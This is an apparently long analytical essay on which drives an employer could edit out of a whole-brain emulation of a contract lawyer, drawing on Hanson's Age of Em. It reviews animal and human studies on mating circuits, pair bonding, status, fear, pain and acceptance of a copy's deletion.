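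*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports that a small set of cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus, which have a receptor called Cckar, is both necessary and sufficient for a female mouse to accept a male. The excitability of these cells changes over the reproductive cycle. *Reproductive function and behaviors* describes an experiment in which silencing them greatly reduced lordosis, the posture in which a female accepts a male, but the females still retrieved and defended their pups. When the researchers silenced neighbouring cells that lacked the receptor, lordosis continued but the mothers stopped defending their young. An editor who removed the second cell type by mistake would therefore keep the sexual behaviour and remove a parent's protectiveness.

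The preoptic area can also restrain sexual behaviour in females. *Post-ejaculatory inhibition of female sexual drive via heterogeneous neuronal ensembles* reports cells there that respond when the male ejaculates. When the researchers activated these cells, females sniffed the male less and were less receptive. They also spent more time away from him in a cage where they could choose when to approach. Time spent away is better evidence about motivation than lordosis, because the females were free to leave. The results suggest that an editor might have to activate preoptic cells in a female to get the effect that silencing other preoptic cells has in a male.

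### What happens when people lose sex hormones

Castration is a crude version of this edit, and people have practiced it for centuries. Hanson cites research in which castrated men tended to be less aggressive and obsessive, better at doing several things at once, and more sympathetic and sociable, all of which an employer might welcome. But these findings may not apply to the lawyer, whose brain has already been through puberty. Historical eunuchs often lived unusual lives, and some were castrated before puberty, so their brains developed without the usual hormones.

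The closest human experiment to clamping a hormone is a 2013 study by Joel Finkelstein and colleagues. They shut down the natural testosterone of healthy men aged 20 to 50, then gave them different replacement doses for 16 weeks. Men on lower doses generally had weaker sexual desire. A second group also took a drug that stops the body turning testosterone into oestrogen, and their results showed that the loss of oestrogen contributed to the decline. An editor who wanted to reduce desire in a male emulation would therefore have at least two hormone levels to set.

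In 1998 Ariel Rösler and Eliezer Witztum reported on 30 men with severe paraphilias, most of them paedophiles, who received monthly injections that lowered their testosterone to about the level that castration produces. The men reported an average of 48 deviant fantasies a week before treatment and none during it. However, the study had no untreated group for comparison, and the men had strong reasons to say that the treatment worked.

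Surgical castration looks less reliable. For a 1981 report, Nikolaus Heim questioned 39 released sex offenders who had agreed to castration in West German prisons, and 31% said they could still have intercourse. Castration had the strongest effect on men who underwent it between the ages of 46 and 59. Heim asked about sexual ability, while the 1998 study measured deviant fantasies, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, Heim's findings suggest that some people can stay sexually active for years after a large loss of hormones.

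Mating experience seems to help sexual behaviour persist after castration. In experiments on cats in the 1950s, Jay Rosenblatt and Lester Aronson found that experienced males often kept mounting females for months after the operation, while inexperienced males mostly didn't. *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference* offers a possible explanation. In rodents, sexual experience strengthens dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Cues linked to past sex also come to activate some of the same circuits as sex itself, and castration doesn't directly erase either change.

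The side effects on mood and energy would matter more to an employer. Doctors also lower testosterone to treat prostate cancer, and patients often report fatigue. In 2017, Kevin Nead and colleagues pooled studies of about 170,000 men with prostate cancer and found a 41% higher risk of depression among those who had this treatment. Some of the difference may come from the illness, since men with more advanced cancer are more likely to have the treatment. The evidence on thinking is more reassuring. In 2014, Heather McGinty and colleagues combined 14 smaller studies and found worse performance in only one of seven areas, tasks that combine vision and movement.

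Some of these problems might not affect an emulation. Low testosterone causes muscle loss, anaemia and hot flushes, which can make a person tired, but an emulation has no muscles or blood unless somebody simulates them. Nobody knows how much of the fatigue would remain. Almost all of this evidence comes from men.

The evidence on antidepressants includes women. In 2001, Ángel Montejo and colleagues reported on 1,022 outpatients in Spain whose sexual function had been normal before they took antidepressants. About 59% developed some sexual problem, including 71% of those on paroxetine (Paxil). So Alexander is right that a crude version of the edit already exists. But these figures include delayed orgasm as well as lost desire, and someone with delayed orgasm may think about sex just as often as before. Some patients also say the drugs blunt their emotions in general.

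### Pair bonds without the oxytocin receptor

The lawyer also misses her husband, and removing her sexual desire might not change that. *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* notes that, in both people and rodents, mating helps a pair bond form but isn't necessary.

Most of what scientists know about the biology of pair bonding comes from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. For decades the evidence suggested that bonding depended on oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a neuromodulator. Giving voles oxytocin made them bond, and drugs that blocked its receptor prevented bonding. If human attachment worked the same way, someone editing an emulation could reduce attachment by making one type of receptor less active.

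Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested this by breeding voles without the receptor. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make three lines, each with a different mutation, and confirmed with a radioactive tracer that none had working receptors. Each vole lived with a normal vole of the opposite sex for seven days, then could choose between its partner and a stranger.

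Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their partners than with strangers. They generally attacked strangers as normal voles do, although males from one line didn't clearly attack strangers more than partners. The mutant mothers raised some pups, though fewer and lighter ones than normal mothers did, whereas mice without the receptor can't release milk and all their pups die.

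Berendzen and colleagues suggest that the drugs may have worked by also affecting other receptors, or that voles born without the oxytocin receptor may have developed another way to bond. Oxytocin can also act through a receptor for vasopressin, a closely related hormone. Blocking the vasopressin receptor before mating can prevent male voles from preferring their partners, according to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*.

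Which explanation is right matters a great deal for an emulation. The lawyer's brain grew up with oxytocin receptors, so deleting them from her emulation would be more like giving an adult vole a drug than like breeding a vole without them. If the mutant voles bonded because their brains had developed a substitute, she might not have one. But much of the drug research tested whether a new bond would form, so its results may not apply to her marriage, which is already years old.

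Later experiments found subtler changes. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, showed that preferring a partner and rejecting strangers are separable parts of a bond. Voles without the oxytocin receptor took longer to develop a preference for a partner and were less inclined to reject new potential mates. Normal females were also friendlier and less aggressive around males that lacked the receptor. An earlier version of the paper reported that normal males preferred normal females to mutant ones, but the team withdrew that finding after discovering that it had swapped the labels on the females.

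*Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect differs by sex. After only six hours together, all ten mutant females preferred their partners, and they avoided strangers more than normal females did. After five days together, all ten normal males preferred their partners, but of the nine mutant males, five preferred the partner, three preferred the stranger and one had no strong preference. With groups this small, the proportions could easily change in a larger study. But the same edit apparently left some males preferring their partners and made others prefer strangers, which is the kind of individual difference Shulman warned about.

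Losing the receptor impaired friendships more than pair bonds. Sanders describes a 2025 study at the University of California, Berkeley, in which normal voles preferred a companion after a day together, but voles without the receptor took up to a week to form that preference. When the researchers put established companions into a larger group, the normal voles stayed near the animals they knew before mixing with the others. The mutants mixed at once, as if they had no companion there. Normal females also pressed a lever more often to reach a friend than a stranger. Mutant females still pressed more often for a mate than for a stranger, but they did not do so for a friend.

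If people resemble voles in this respect, an employer who deleted the lawyer's oxytocin receptors to end her attachment to her husband might leave her still missing him but no longer caring which colleagues she worked with.

### What a cut would take with it

| Edit | What it might remove | What else might change |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the male preoptic cells | Mating | No other effect noticed in mice, but sexual interest may remain |
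| Silence cells in the bed nucleus | Mating and probably some sexual interest | Aggression and the pursuit of other rewards |
| Silence the female Cckar cells | Acceptance of a mate | Care of young continues in mice; effects on other motives are unknown |
| Lower sex hormones | Much sexual desire, but not in everyone | Mood and energy |
| Remove oxytocin receptors | The speed and selectivity of new bonds | Friendships, probably more than pair bonds |

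An editor could probably remove the act of mating most cleanly, but an emulation's employer has the least reason to care about it. Desire is a more useful target. Hormones would probably reduce it, but they act slowly. Switching desire off only during tasks would limit the harm if the circuit responded quickly enough, and a switch that quick would have to silence cells instead of relying on hormones.

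The lawyer's affection for her husband would probably outlast either edit because it rests partly on years of memories, though a preoptic cut might weaken it. *Sexual coordination in a whole-brain map of prairie vole pair bonding* suggests that links between the preoptic area and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, may help maintain established bonds. It also identifies the bed nucleus as a likely route from sexual experience to bonding. Neither suggestion has been tested directly.

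If the firm objects that the lawyer is unhappy without him, it might do better to add something than to remove her attachment. A prairie vole separated from its mate shows signs of depression, and *Intrinsic links among sex, emotion, and reproduction* reports that oxytocin delivered to the nucleus accumbens reverses them. A similar change might ease the lawyer's distress, though nobody has shown that it would work in people or that it would help her draft faster.

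Her wish to please clients is harder to assess because none of these experiments measured anything similar. Reports of sympathetic, sociable eunuchs suggest that it could survive the loss of sex hormones. Editing the reward system would be riskier. *Neural and Hormonal Control of Sexual Behavior* describes how sex releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and the same pathway helps animals learn from many other rewards. An editor who blocked it to make sex unrewarding could also take away the satisfaction she gets from a client's thanks.

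Damage to friendships would matter more to the teams Hanson expects elsewhere in the economy than to a spur that drafts alone for an hour. He imagines groups of emulations who are copied together, socialise mainly with one another and almost never break up. Their friendships would already be formed when they were copied, so slow bonding would do them little harm. But the Berkeley voles lost track of existing companions as soon as they joined a larger group, and edited lawyers might likewise lose track of their teammates when the firm merged their team with another department.

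## Removing concern for status

The contract lawyer also resents a colleague's promotion, and her employer might want to remove whatever makes her care. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone. Status differs from power. *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a political adviser unknown to the public, who can have a great deal of power and almost no status.

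Few writers on emulation have discussed removing the drive for status. Hanson describes how ranks would form among ems, and Alexander's review deals more with sex and concentration. Most of the argument therefore rests on analogy with mice and living people.

### Dominance and prestige

Many psychologists think people reach high rank by two routes. Dominance is rank gained by force or threat, as when a partner in a firm gets his way because he can ruin careers. Prestige is rank that others give freely to someone whose skill or knowledge they respect. Cheng and colleagues (2013) found that people gained influence in groups by both routes, but that prestigious members were liked and dominant ones were disliked.

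*Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) treats the theory that there are two routes to status as one of three rivals. The other two explain status by competence alone or by conflict alone.

An employer would care about the answer because it would probably want the lawyer to stop bullying juniors but still want her clients' respect. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* describes dominance and prestige as largely independent, but the evidence is mostly behavioural. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* reports that almost no human brain-imaging study has separated freely given respect from rank in general. Animal studies can't supply this evidence, because *By Reverence, Not Fear* reports virtually no evidence of prestige in other species. The experiments on mice are therefore about dominance, while the lawyer's complaint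 is at least partly about prestige.

### What the drive costs an employer

Concern for status takes time. The lawyer may spend part of her day making sure a partner notices her work, or write a clause to look clever when a plain one would do. Much of this effort cancels out across the firm, because each lawyer who moves up the ranking pushes another down. The losers may then stop sharing information with the winners.

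Concern for status can also distort advice. A lawyer who wants a partner's approval may not tell him that his deal is bad. Hanson expects emulations to flatter their bosses more than people do today and criticise them less, because he thinks emulations will act like people who are good at getting and keeping power. If he is right, competition among emulations would make their advice less honest, and a firm that relied on that advice would have a reason to intervene.

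In Hanson's scenario, ems rank one another largely by speed. Bosses run fast so they can coordinate more work. Speeds cluster at levels about eight times apart, which produces distinct classes. Retired ems and living humans rank low because they are slow and can't compete for jobs. Hanson thinks ems would show off less than people do because they would be poorer and know each other better. But a lineage might still pay for a young member to do something impressive so that many older copies could brag about it.

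Hanson defends keeping love and sex on the grounds that attending to relationships helps workers get ahead, and in *Alexander on Age of Em* he applies the same argument to office politics. That argument is also a reason to keep concern for status. But what helps a worker beat her colleagues doesn't always help the firm. The firm gains if a lawyer rises because clients trust her and warn her early about trouble, but not if she rises by taking credit for someone else's draft. Hanson offers no figures on how often politics rewards useful work. A worker could also be good at managing relationships without much wanting to outrank anyone.

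### What the drive does for a group

A lawyer may check a clause a third time because she would be ashamed if a colleague found a mistake in it. Her employer gets that extra care without paying for it. Nave and colleagues point out that hierarchies can also reduce fights over resources and help leaders and followers coordinate.

Another argument for keeping the drive is that it helps people learn. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White theorize that people defer to experts in return for the chance to watch them work. *By Reverence, Not Fear* cites an experiment in which young children were twice as likely to copy an adult whom bystanders were watching as one whom bystanders ignored. But copying whoever others watch only works if those others are right about whom to watch, and *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found that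 neither prestige nor dominance was related to people's knowledge of the task.

Emulations might need status as a guide to skill less than people do. Hanson expects ems to make more use of track records, which would show who drafts well, and a firm could train one lawyer and copy her. The theory also involves two motives, admiration for skilled people and the wish to be respected, which an editor might be able to separate. If the firm removed only the lawyer's wish to be respected, she might still admire good lawyers and learn from them, but she would lose one of her reasons for tolerating juniors who wanted to learn from her.

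### Making low-ranking mice win

Mice that share a cage form a stable social ranking. Researchers measure it by sending two mice into opposite ends of a tube too narrow for them to pass each other, and the one that backs out loses. In *Bidirectional Control of Social Hierarchy by Synaptic Efficacy in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2011) found that higher-ranking mice had stronger excitatory synapses in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain.

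Strong synapses in high-ranking mice might have been a result of their rank, so researchers changed the synapses to see whether rank would change too. *Climbing up the social ladder* (Institute of Neuroscience, 2011) describes how they used a virus to deliver GluR4, a gene that helps build receptors for fast signals between neurons. This strengthened the synapses, and low-ranking mice moved up. A fragment of the same gene weakened the synapses, and high-ranking mice moved down. Changing one receptor setting in one region of an emulation would be a similar edit. However, *One gene turns low-ranking mice into alpha-rodents* (Yong, 2011) reports that the promoted mice also sang more to females and the demoted mice sang less.

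Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, produced a much faster change. They found neurons in the upper part of the same region that fired when a mouse made an effort in the tube. Activating the region with light made the mouse win immediately, and inhibiting it made the mouse lose immediately. Zhejiang University's *The Secret of "Winner-Effect" revealed by ZJU Scientists* (2017) reports that, with stimulation, low-ranking mice won 90% of contests against mice that normally beat them.

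Some of these mice returned to their old rank afterwards, but others kept the new one. They also became more combative, without stimulation, in a different contest for the warm corner of a cage with an ice-cold floor. Zhou and colleagues traced the lasting change to synapses that past victories had apparently altered, which carry signals to the region from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain.

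The experiments don't show that the mice wanted status more. Hailan Hu, who led both teams, said that stimulation increased "perseverance, motivational drive, grit" and that the effect was not aggressiveness as such. The region is also part of the cortex, which in Byrnes's theory stores what an animal has learned. The researchers may therefore have changed how hard a mouse was willing to push, or how likely it thought it was to win, without changing any inborn desire for status.

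This would be a bad result for the lawyer's employer, because part of her job is to hold out for a clause when the other side's lawyer wants it removed. If people have a similar circuit and the firm reduced its activity, she might stop minding about the promotion but also give in quickly when negotiating.

### Newer work on the circuits

Later experiments suggest that the edit would have to target fewer cells and would be harder to get right, because changing the wrong cells could make the lawyer more competitive. *Behavioral tests for the assessment of social hierarchy in mice* reports that mice compete more when researchers inhibit one type of neuron in the upper prefrontal region and less when they inhibit another. *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit* reports that in a neighbouring area, the caudal anterior cingulate cortex, the main neurons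 were less active in top-ranked mice than in third-ranked ones. The pattern was reversed in the upper prefrontal region.

*Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit* repeated the stimulation experiment and again found that mice pushed more. It also identified a path from the lower prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens that low-ranking mice need to start a challenge against a dominant opponent. Stimulating this path didn't make them push more, so experiments that only switch circuits on would have missed it. An employer might silence the human equivalent, if there is one, to reduce friction, but an emulated lawyer might then never tell a senior partner that a clause was void.

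*Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata* reports that stimulating neurons in the substantia nigra, far from the cortex, also raised the rank of male mice. Dominance may not be a single trait, even in mice. *Prefrontal and Subcortical c-Fos Mapping of Reward Responses* ranked mice by their success in competing for a reward, urine marking and fighting, and concluded that the three rankings captured different aspects of dominance.

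### Testosterone and rank in people

In people, researchers have mostly tried changing a hormone. Nave and colleagues gave 125 men testosterone gel and 118 a placebo, then asked about clothing brands and other products. The testosterone group had a somewhat stronger preference for the higher-status brands. They also rated products more highly when an advertisement stressed status, but not when it stressed power or quality. A chemical that selective would be useful for editing an emulation, but the differences were only about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and the men didn't have to buy anything.

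A much larger trial gives reason for doubt. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men either a placebo or a dose of testosterone that typically raises blood levels by 60 to 80%. They tested nine predictions about generosity, trust, risk and competition, and found evidence for none of them. The share of men who chose to compete for their pay differed between the groups by about two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

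Gideon Nave, who led the brand study, also co-authored the trial. In the trial, a result counted as significant only if chance alone would produce one as large less than 0.5% of the time. The figures for the two main brand results were 4% and 2%, so those results are only suggestive by that standard. The trial included no questions about brands, so it doesn't directly refute them.

The effect of testosterone may also depend on a man's position. In *Exogenous testosterone increases status-seeking motivation in men with unstable low social status* (2020), 173 men competed in contests that required real effort. Testosterone made low-ranked men compete harder when their rank could change and less hard when it was fixed. If that holds up, the same hormone setting could have opposite effects in a firm with open promotion and a firm with permanent grades. All three studies added testosterone to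 men, whereas the lawyer is a woman and an employer would presumably want to reduce something.

Field studies have found opposite effects of telling workers their rank. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and Mareike Nossol, in *Tournaments Without Prizes* (2011), studied a German warehouse that began telling workers how they ranked in pay and productivity. Productivity rose by about 7%, even though pay didn't depend on rank. Iwan Barankay, in *Rank Incentives* (2012), ran a three-year randomised trial with furniture salespeople and found that sales rose by 11% when the firm stopped telling them their rank.

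These studies changed what workers knew without altering their brains. An employer could do the same with emulations at almost no cost by keeping the lawyer from finding out who was promoted. It could also test on copies of her which policy works better before trying any edit.

### Whether there is a single drive to cut

Anderson and colleagues argue that the desire for status is fundamental. They reviewed evidence that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much status others give them, and that people do many things to manage their status. They also found that status mattered across cultures, ages and personalities, and that the need to belong didn't fully explain why.

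Even if concern for status is universal, it could come from something broader, such as the response to approval. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes explains status, dominance and prestige as growing out of situations where two people want different things, and one mostly leads while the other mostly follows. On this account, someone editing an emulated lawyer to remove her concern for status would have to change how strongly she presses for what she wants, which would affect her negotiations as well as her rivalries.

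Another criticism is that theories of status explain too much. Alexander's *Contra Simler on Prestige* (2015) passes on a challenge from another blogger. At a medical conference attended by top professors, established doctors and new residents, the women in one group wore conspicuous jewellery. Status theories don't clearly predict which group, since the professors might be displaying their wealth and the residents might be trying to impress.

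A firm would have the same trouble checking its edit. If the lawyer stopped mentioning the promotion, she might have lost interest in status or worked out that modesty impresses her employer. Looking inside the emulation would help only if the firm knew which activity to look for.

### What else might go

Persistence is most clearly at risk, because the prefrontal cells in mice seem to control effort. Confidence may be at risk too. *Prefrontal cortical control of a brainstem social behavior circuit* found that the connection from the medial prefrontal cortex to a defensive area of the brainstem weakened in mice that lost to other mice, and that inhibiting this connection directly made mice behave as if they had been defeated. A firm that weakened the wrong connection in an emulated lawyer might make her act defeated rather than indifferent to winning. Changing testosterone may pose less risk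 to confidence, since PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn't make men overconfident* reports that a dose had no effect on men's overconfidence.

Learning from others depends on prestige, so it might not survive the removal of concern for status. Nobody has tested this, but research on mice gives some reason for concern. *Atypical social behaviors in mouse models for Rett syndrome* notes that the circuits for recognising other animals overlap with those for aggression and hierarchy. The shared regions include the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which also takes part in mating. Removing concern for status could therefore impair recognition too. An emulated lawyer who was worse at telling people apart, or at remembering what to expect from them, would have trouble learning from the right people.

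Her employer could avoid these risks by filling the department with copies of her. Hanson expects lineages to discourage their members from competing with one another, and a person might not mind being outranked by a copy of herself. But the other copies might still mind, because the promoted one would run faster and within days have more experience, and they would know that she had started out no better than they were.

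## Removing fear, pain and the wish to survive

The contract lawyer also objects to the firm's plan to run a copy of her for an afternoon and then end it. Her drive to protect herself, which the firm might hope to remove, includes at least four different things. When she touches a hot pan, a reflex pulls her hand away before she feels anything. Then the burn hurts. If the pan catches fire, she is afraid. If a friend asked her over lunch whether she wanted to be alive next year, she would say yes without feeling any pain or fear.

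Injuries and rare mutations sometimes remove one of these and leave others intact, so each would probably need its own edit.

| Part of self-protection | What it mainly depends on | What an editor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexes to harm | Spinal cord and brainstem | Leave out the spinal cord or silence brainstem cells |
| Pain | Signals from nerves in the body and many brain regions that respond to them | Stop supplying the signals |
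| Fear | The amygdala for outside threats, deeper regions for panic | Silence cells in each circuit separately |
| Wish to go on existing | Learned goals and beliefs | No known setting to change |

An emulation might lose some reflexes before anyone edited it. The circuit that jerks a hand away from heat runs through the spinal cord, which a brain scan leaves out. This reflex doesn't require felt pain, since people with a complete spinal injury may pull a foot away from a pinprick they can't feel. An emulation doing desk work in a virtual environment would have little need for it. If an emulation controlled a robot, engineers could write ordinary software to pull the robot's hand back.

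### Fear of outside threats

The amygdala, a pair of cell clusters deep in the brain, helps produce fear at the sight or sound of danger. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, can destroy both clusters. In the best-known case, a woman referred to as S.M. has felt almost no fear of outside threats since adolescence.

*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten S.M., a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain. In a pet shop she held a snake for more than three minutes and asked 15 times to touch a larger one, although an employee kept telling her the larger snakes could bite. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale of 0 to 10. In a haunted house she led a group of strangers through the dark and scared one of the actors by poking him in the head.

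S.M. scores in the normal range on tests of intelligence, memory and language, and she still feels anger, disgust, sadness and happiness. An employer might like much of this profile, but she has been robbed at knifepoint and gunpoint, and was nearly killed in an act of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues think her difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them contributed to this. She also lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, and a single case can't show how much each factor mattered.

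For three months, S.M. carried a handheld computer that prompted her at random moments to rate 50 emotions. Across 156 sets of ratings, she consistently gave the lowest score to only six emotions, including fear, guilt and shame. She may have had little to be ashamed of in those months. But if removing fear also removes shame, the edit might make an emulated lawyer less careful, because the prospect of shame is one reason she checks a clause a third time.

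S.M.'s beliefs didn't keep her away from danger either. She had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them, but when she saw some, she was overcome with curiosity. An emulated lawyer without fear might likewise explain why a client should never accept unlimited liability and still leave the clause in the contract.

### Panic from inside the body

The researchers later asked S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage to take one breath of a gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. All three gasped, panicked and tried to tear off their masks, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013). Of 12 healthy volunteers, 3 panicked. If amygdala damage made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance that the six people who panicked included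 all three patients. The researchers suggest that a healthy amygdala may normally restrain panic.

Before the test, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up, while the patients showed no fear. The patients lacked anticipatory fear but still felt terror when their bodies detected danger.

Deleting the amygdala from an emulation would not remove the panic that high carbon dioxide causes, and might make it easier to trigger. But an emulation has no blood, so software would supply its carbon dioxide level, and its builders could keep that level safe. If they got it wrong, the emulation might feel that it was choking and be unable to relieve the feeling by breathing, because it would have no lungs.

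An editor could target deeper regions instead. *Mapping the neural circuitry of predator fear in the nonhuman primate* describes a pathway in rodents that runs from the amygdala through the hypothalamus to the brainstem and is necessary and sufficient for defence against predators. *Human threat circuits* reports that electrical stimulation of the ventromedial hypothalamus or part of the periaqueductal gray causes feelings of panic in people. Silencing these regions might remove more fear than deleting the amygdala would. But in female mice the ventromedial hypothalamus also contains cells needed for mating and for defending young, so silencing it could affect more than fear.

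Removing only part of the amygdala could strengthen fear reactions. *The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape* describes people who had lost the basolateral amygdala and startled more than healthy people when they faced an immediate threat. Rats froze more and escaped less when researchers silenced the same part. A firm that made this edit to calm an emulated lawyer might instead make the lawyer jumpier and slower to act.

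### Indifference to losses

Most people turn down an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15, although the bet gains them $2.50 on average. Economists call this loss aversion and represent it with a number, λ, that shows how much more a loss matters than a gain of the same size. The value of an even bet with possible gain G and loss L is

½G − ½λL.

The bet has an expected gain of $2.50, and it feels that way if λ is 1. If λ is 2, a typical value in experiments, it feels like a loss of $5.

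In *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (2010), Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs report offering bets to two patients with amygdala damage, one of them known as S.M. Both accepted risky bets much more often than comparable healthy people and showed no aversion to losing money, according to Caltech. They still responded normally to changes in a bet's average return and risk, so they could still judge a bet.

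Removing loss aversion would help a lineage that made many small, favourable bets, but it could ruin one that made large bets. In the monthly bet that multiplies a stake by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, a lineage that weighs losses and gains equally (λ = 1) would stake everything and typically shrink. One that weighs losses twice as heavily (λ = 2) would refuse to bet, although a smaller stake would typically make it richer over time. An employer that removed loss aversion would need another rule for deciding how much to risk. It might also lose part of the service it sells, because clients pay a contract lawyer largely to worry about losses for them.

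The amygdala may not be the right place to make this edit. Researchers have also tested people in games in which they risk a loss to approach a possible reward. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* found less anxious behaviour in twin sisters with amygdala damage than in 17 healthy women, but the twins were tested in Germany and the other women in Switzerland. *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* compared three patients with ten healthy people. It found that damage to the hippocampus, not the amygdala, made people more willing to approach as the possible loss grew. The hippocampus is essential for forming new memories, so removing it to make an emulated lawyer bolder would do more harm than good.

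### People who feel no pain

In 2006 researchers found that mutations disabling a sodium channel called Nav1.7 caused a complete inability to feel pain in three families from northern Pakistan. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006) describes the channel as strongly active in the nerve cells that detect harm. The study covered six people, according to HealthDay's *Rare gene mutation removes all ability to feel pain*. It began with a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on hot coals in street performances. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

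*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and bit her tongue until it had ulcers, without distress. At four she broke a bone in her foot, and doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and missed the fracture for weeks. By five she had learned, through teaching and reasoning, not to bite her fingers. Rules can therefore replace pain in part, but only for dangers that someone has thought of, and they did not help her notice the broken bone.

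Her mental development has been normal. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* (Rodríguez-Blanque, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) reports that some patients have intellectual disabilities, but its 18 articles mainly concern a different form of the condition, in which a mutation kills nerve cells during development and also prevents sweating. The disabilities therefore aren't good evidence that losing pain harms thinking. Losing Nav1.7 does often impair the sense of smell (*Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain*).

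An emulation's builders could avoid even that side effect. They have to supply the body's signals anyway, so they could prevent most bodily pain by leaving out the ones for cuts and burns. This should be safe in virtual reality, because a virtual body needn't be vulnerable to injury. If an emulation controlled a real machine, sensors could report damage, but a report may not be enough to make the emulation stop what it was doing, just as seeing the knives didn't stop the boy in Pakistan.

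Removing pain inside the brain looks harder. Many researchers associate the amygdala, the insula and the anterior cingulate with how unpleasant pain feels, but one patient with extensive damage to all three still felt pain, at times excessively. Blocking signals from the skin would not relieve the lawyer's distress about her husband.

### The woman with little pain or anxiety

A gentler edit might imitate the condition of a 66-year-old Scottish woman whom Abdella Habib and colleagues described in 2019. She needed little pain relief after a hand operation that is usually very painful, and she sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. She scored zero on a standard anxiety questionnaire.

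She lacks a piece of DNA in a gene called FAAH-OUT, which helps keep a neighbouring gene, FAAH, active. She also carries a common variant that weakens FAAH itself. FAAH makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural chemical that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Her anandamide levels are unusually high. An editor could try to copy this by raising the level of that one chemical.

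The woman had lived an ordinary life into her sixties, but she reported forgetting words and misplacing things, which would matter to a lawyer. She is only one person, and she has had both genetic changes since before birth. In a 2012 study by John Huggins and colleagues, a drug that blocks the same enzyme raised anandamide in people with painful knee arthritis but relieved their pain no better than a placebo. Making the change in an adult brain may therefore not reproduce her condition.

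### Forgotten hours

None of these edits would necessarily make the lawyer accept the end of her afternoon. Hanson expects selection to produce that acceptance without them. In 1994 he imagined a copy that might earn a great deal but would probably run out of money and lose its computer. He thought many people would refuse to make such a copy because they would see its failure as a death. Others would see it as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the last copying. He expected the second attitude to spread.

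Suppose each copy costs $1,000 and has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. On average a copy returns twice its cost, but nine out of ten fail. A lineage would decline to make the copies if it would pay more than about $1,100 to avoid the end of each failed copy. A lineage that saw a copy's end as similar to forgetting a party would make them, and if it made enough for its returns to approach the average, it could soon afford many more.

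Spurs depend on the same attitude. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although the lineage loses whatever the spurs learned. A lineage of lawyers that refused to make spurs might have to charge two or three times as much for the same contract. Alexander argues in *Book Review* that the forecast hardly depends on whether deletion is death, because people who think it isn't will volunteer and outcompete the others.

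However, the spur that has to end in the afternoon isn't quite the same person as the lawyer who agreed to it that morning. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* objects that each spur would be a complete human mind with its own identity, which could cause serious conflict. The review concedes that a spur with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to plan a rebellion. Employers could also avoid lineages whose spurs had caused trouble, so selection would act on how spurs behaved as well as on what their originals promised.

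The comparison with a party is more convincing for a copy that has run for an hour than for one that has run for a year. In a passage quoted by Reason, Hanson calls deleting a copy made a few hours ago a fairly small loss, but says that erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great one. A firm could also retire a spur instead of ending it. Hanson expects slow retirement to be very cheap, so a firm might find it easier than persuading the lawyer that she wasn't about to die.

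Theft would be much more frightening to emulations. In 1994 Hanson warned that pirates who stole one copy might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves, without necessarily leaving any physical evidence. He expected emulations to be wary of travelling over networks, and thought some might prefer ending to capture and keep their brains in artificial skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in. In his later book, Hanson still expects most emulations to fear mind-theft, which could also expose their secrets and destroy their investments.

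Competition could therefore favor lineages that readily accepted the ending of a recent copy but were very careful not to lose control of one. An em with S.M.'s difficulty in noticing threats might be easy to steal. A thief would have one less way to coerce an em that couldn't feel pain, but if he had the whole file, he might be able to switch pain back on.

### Why a fearless mind might still resist

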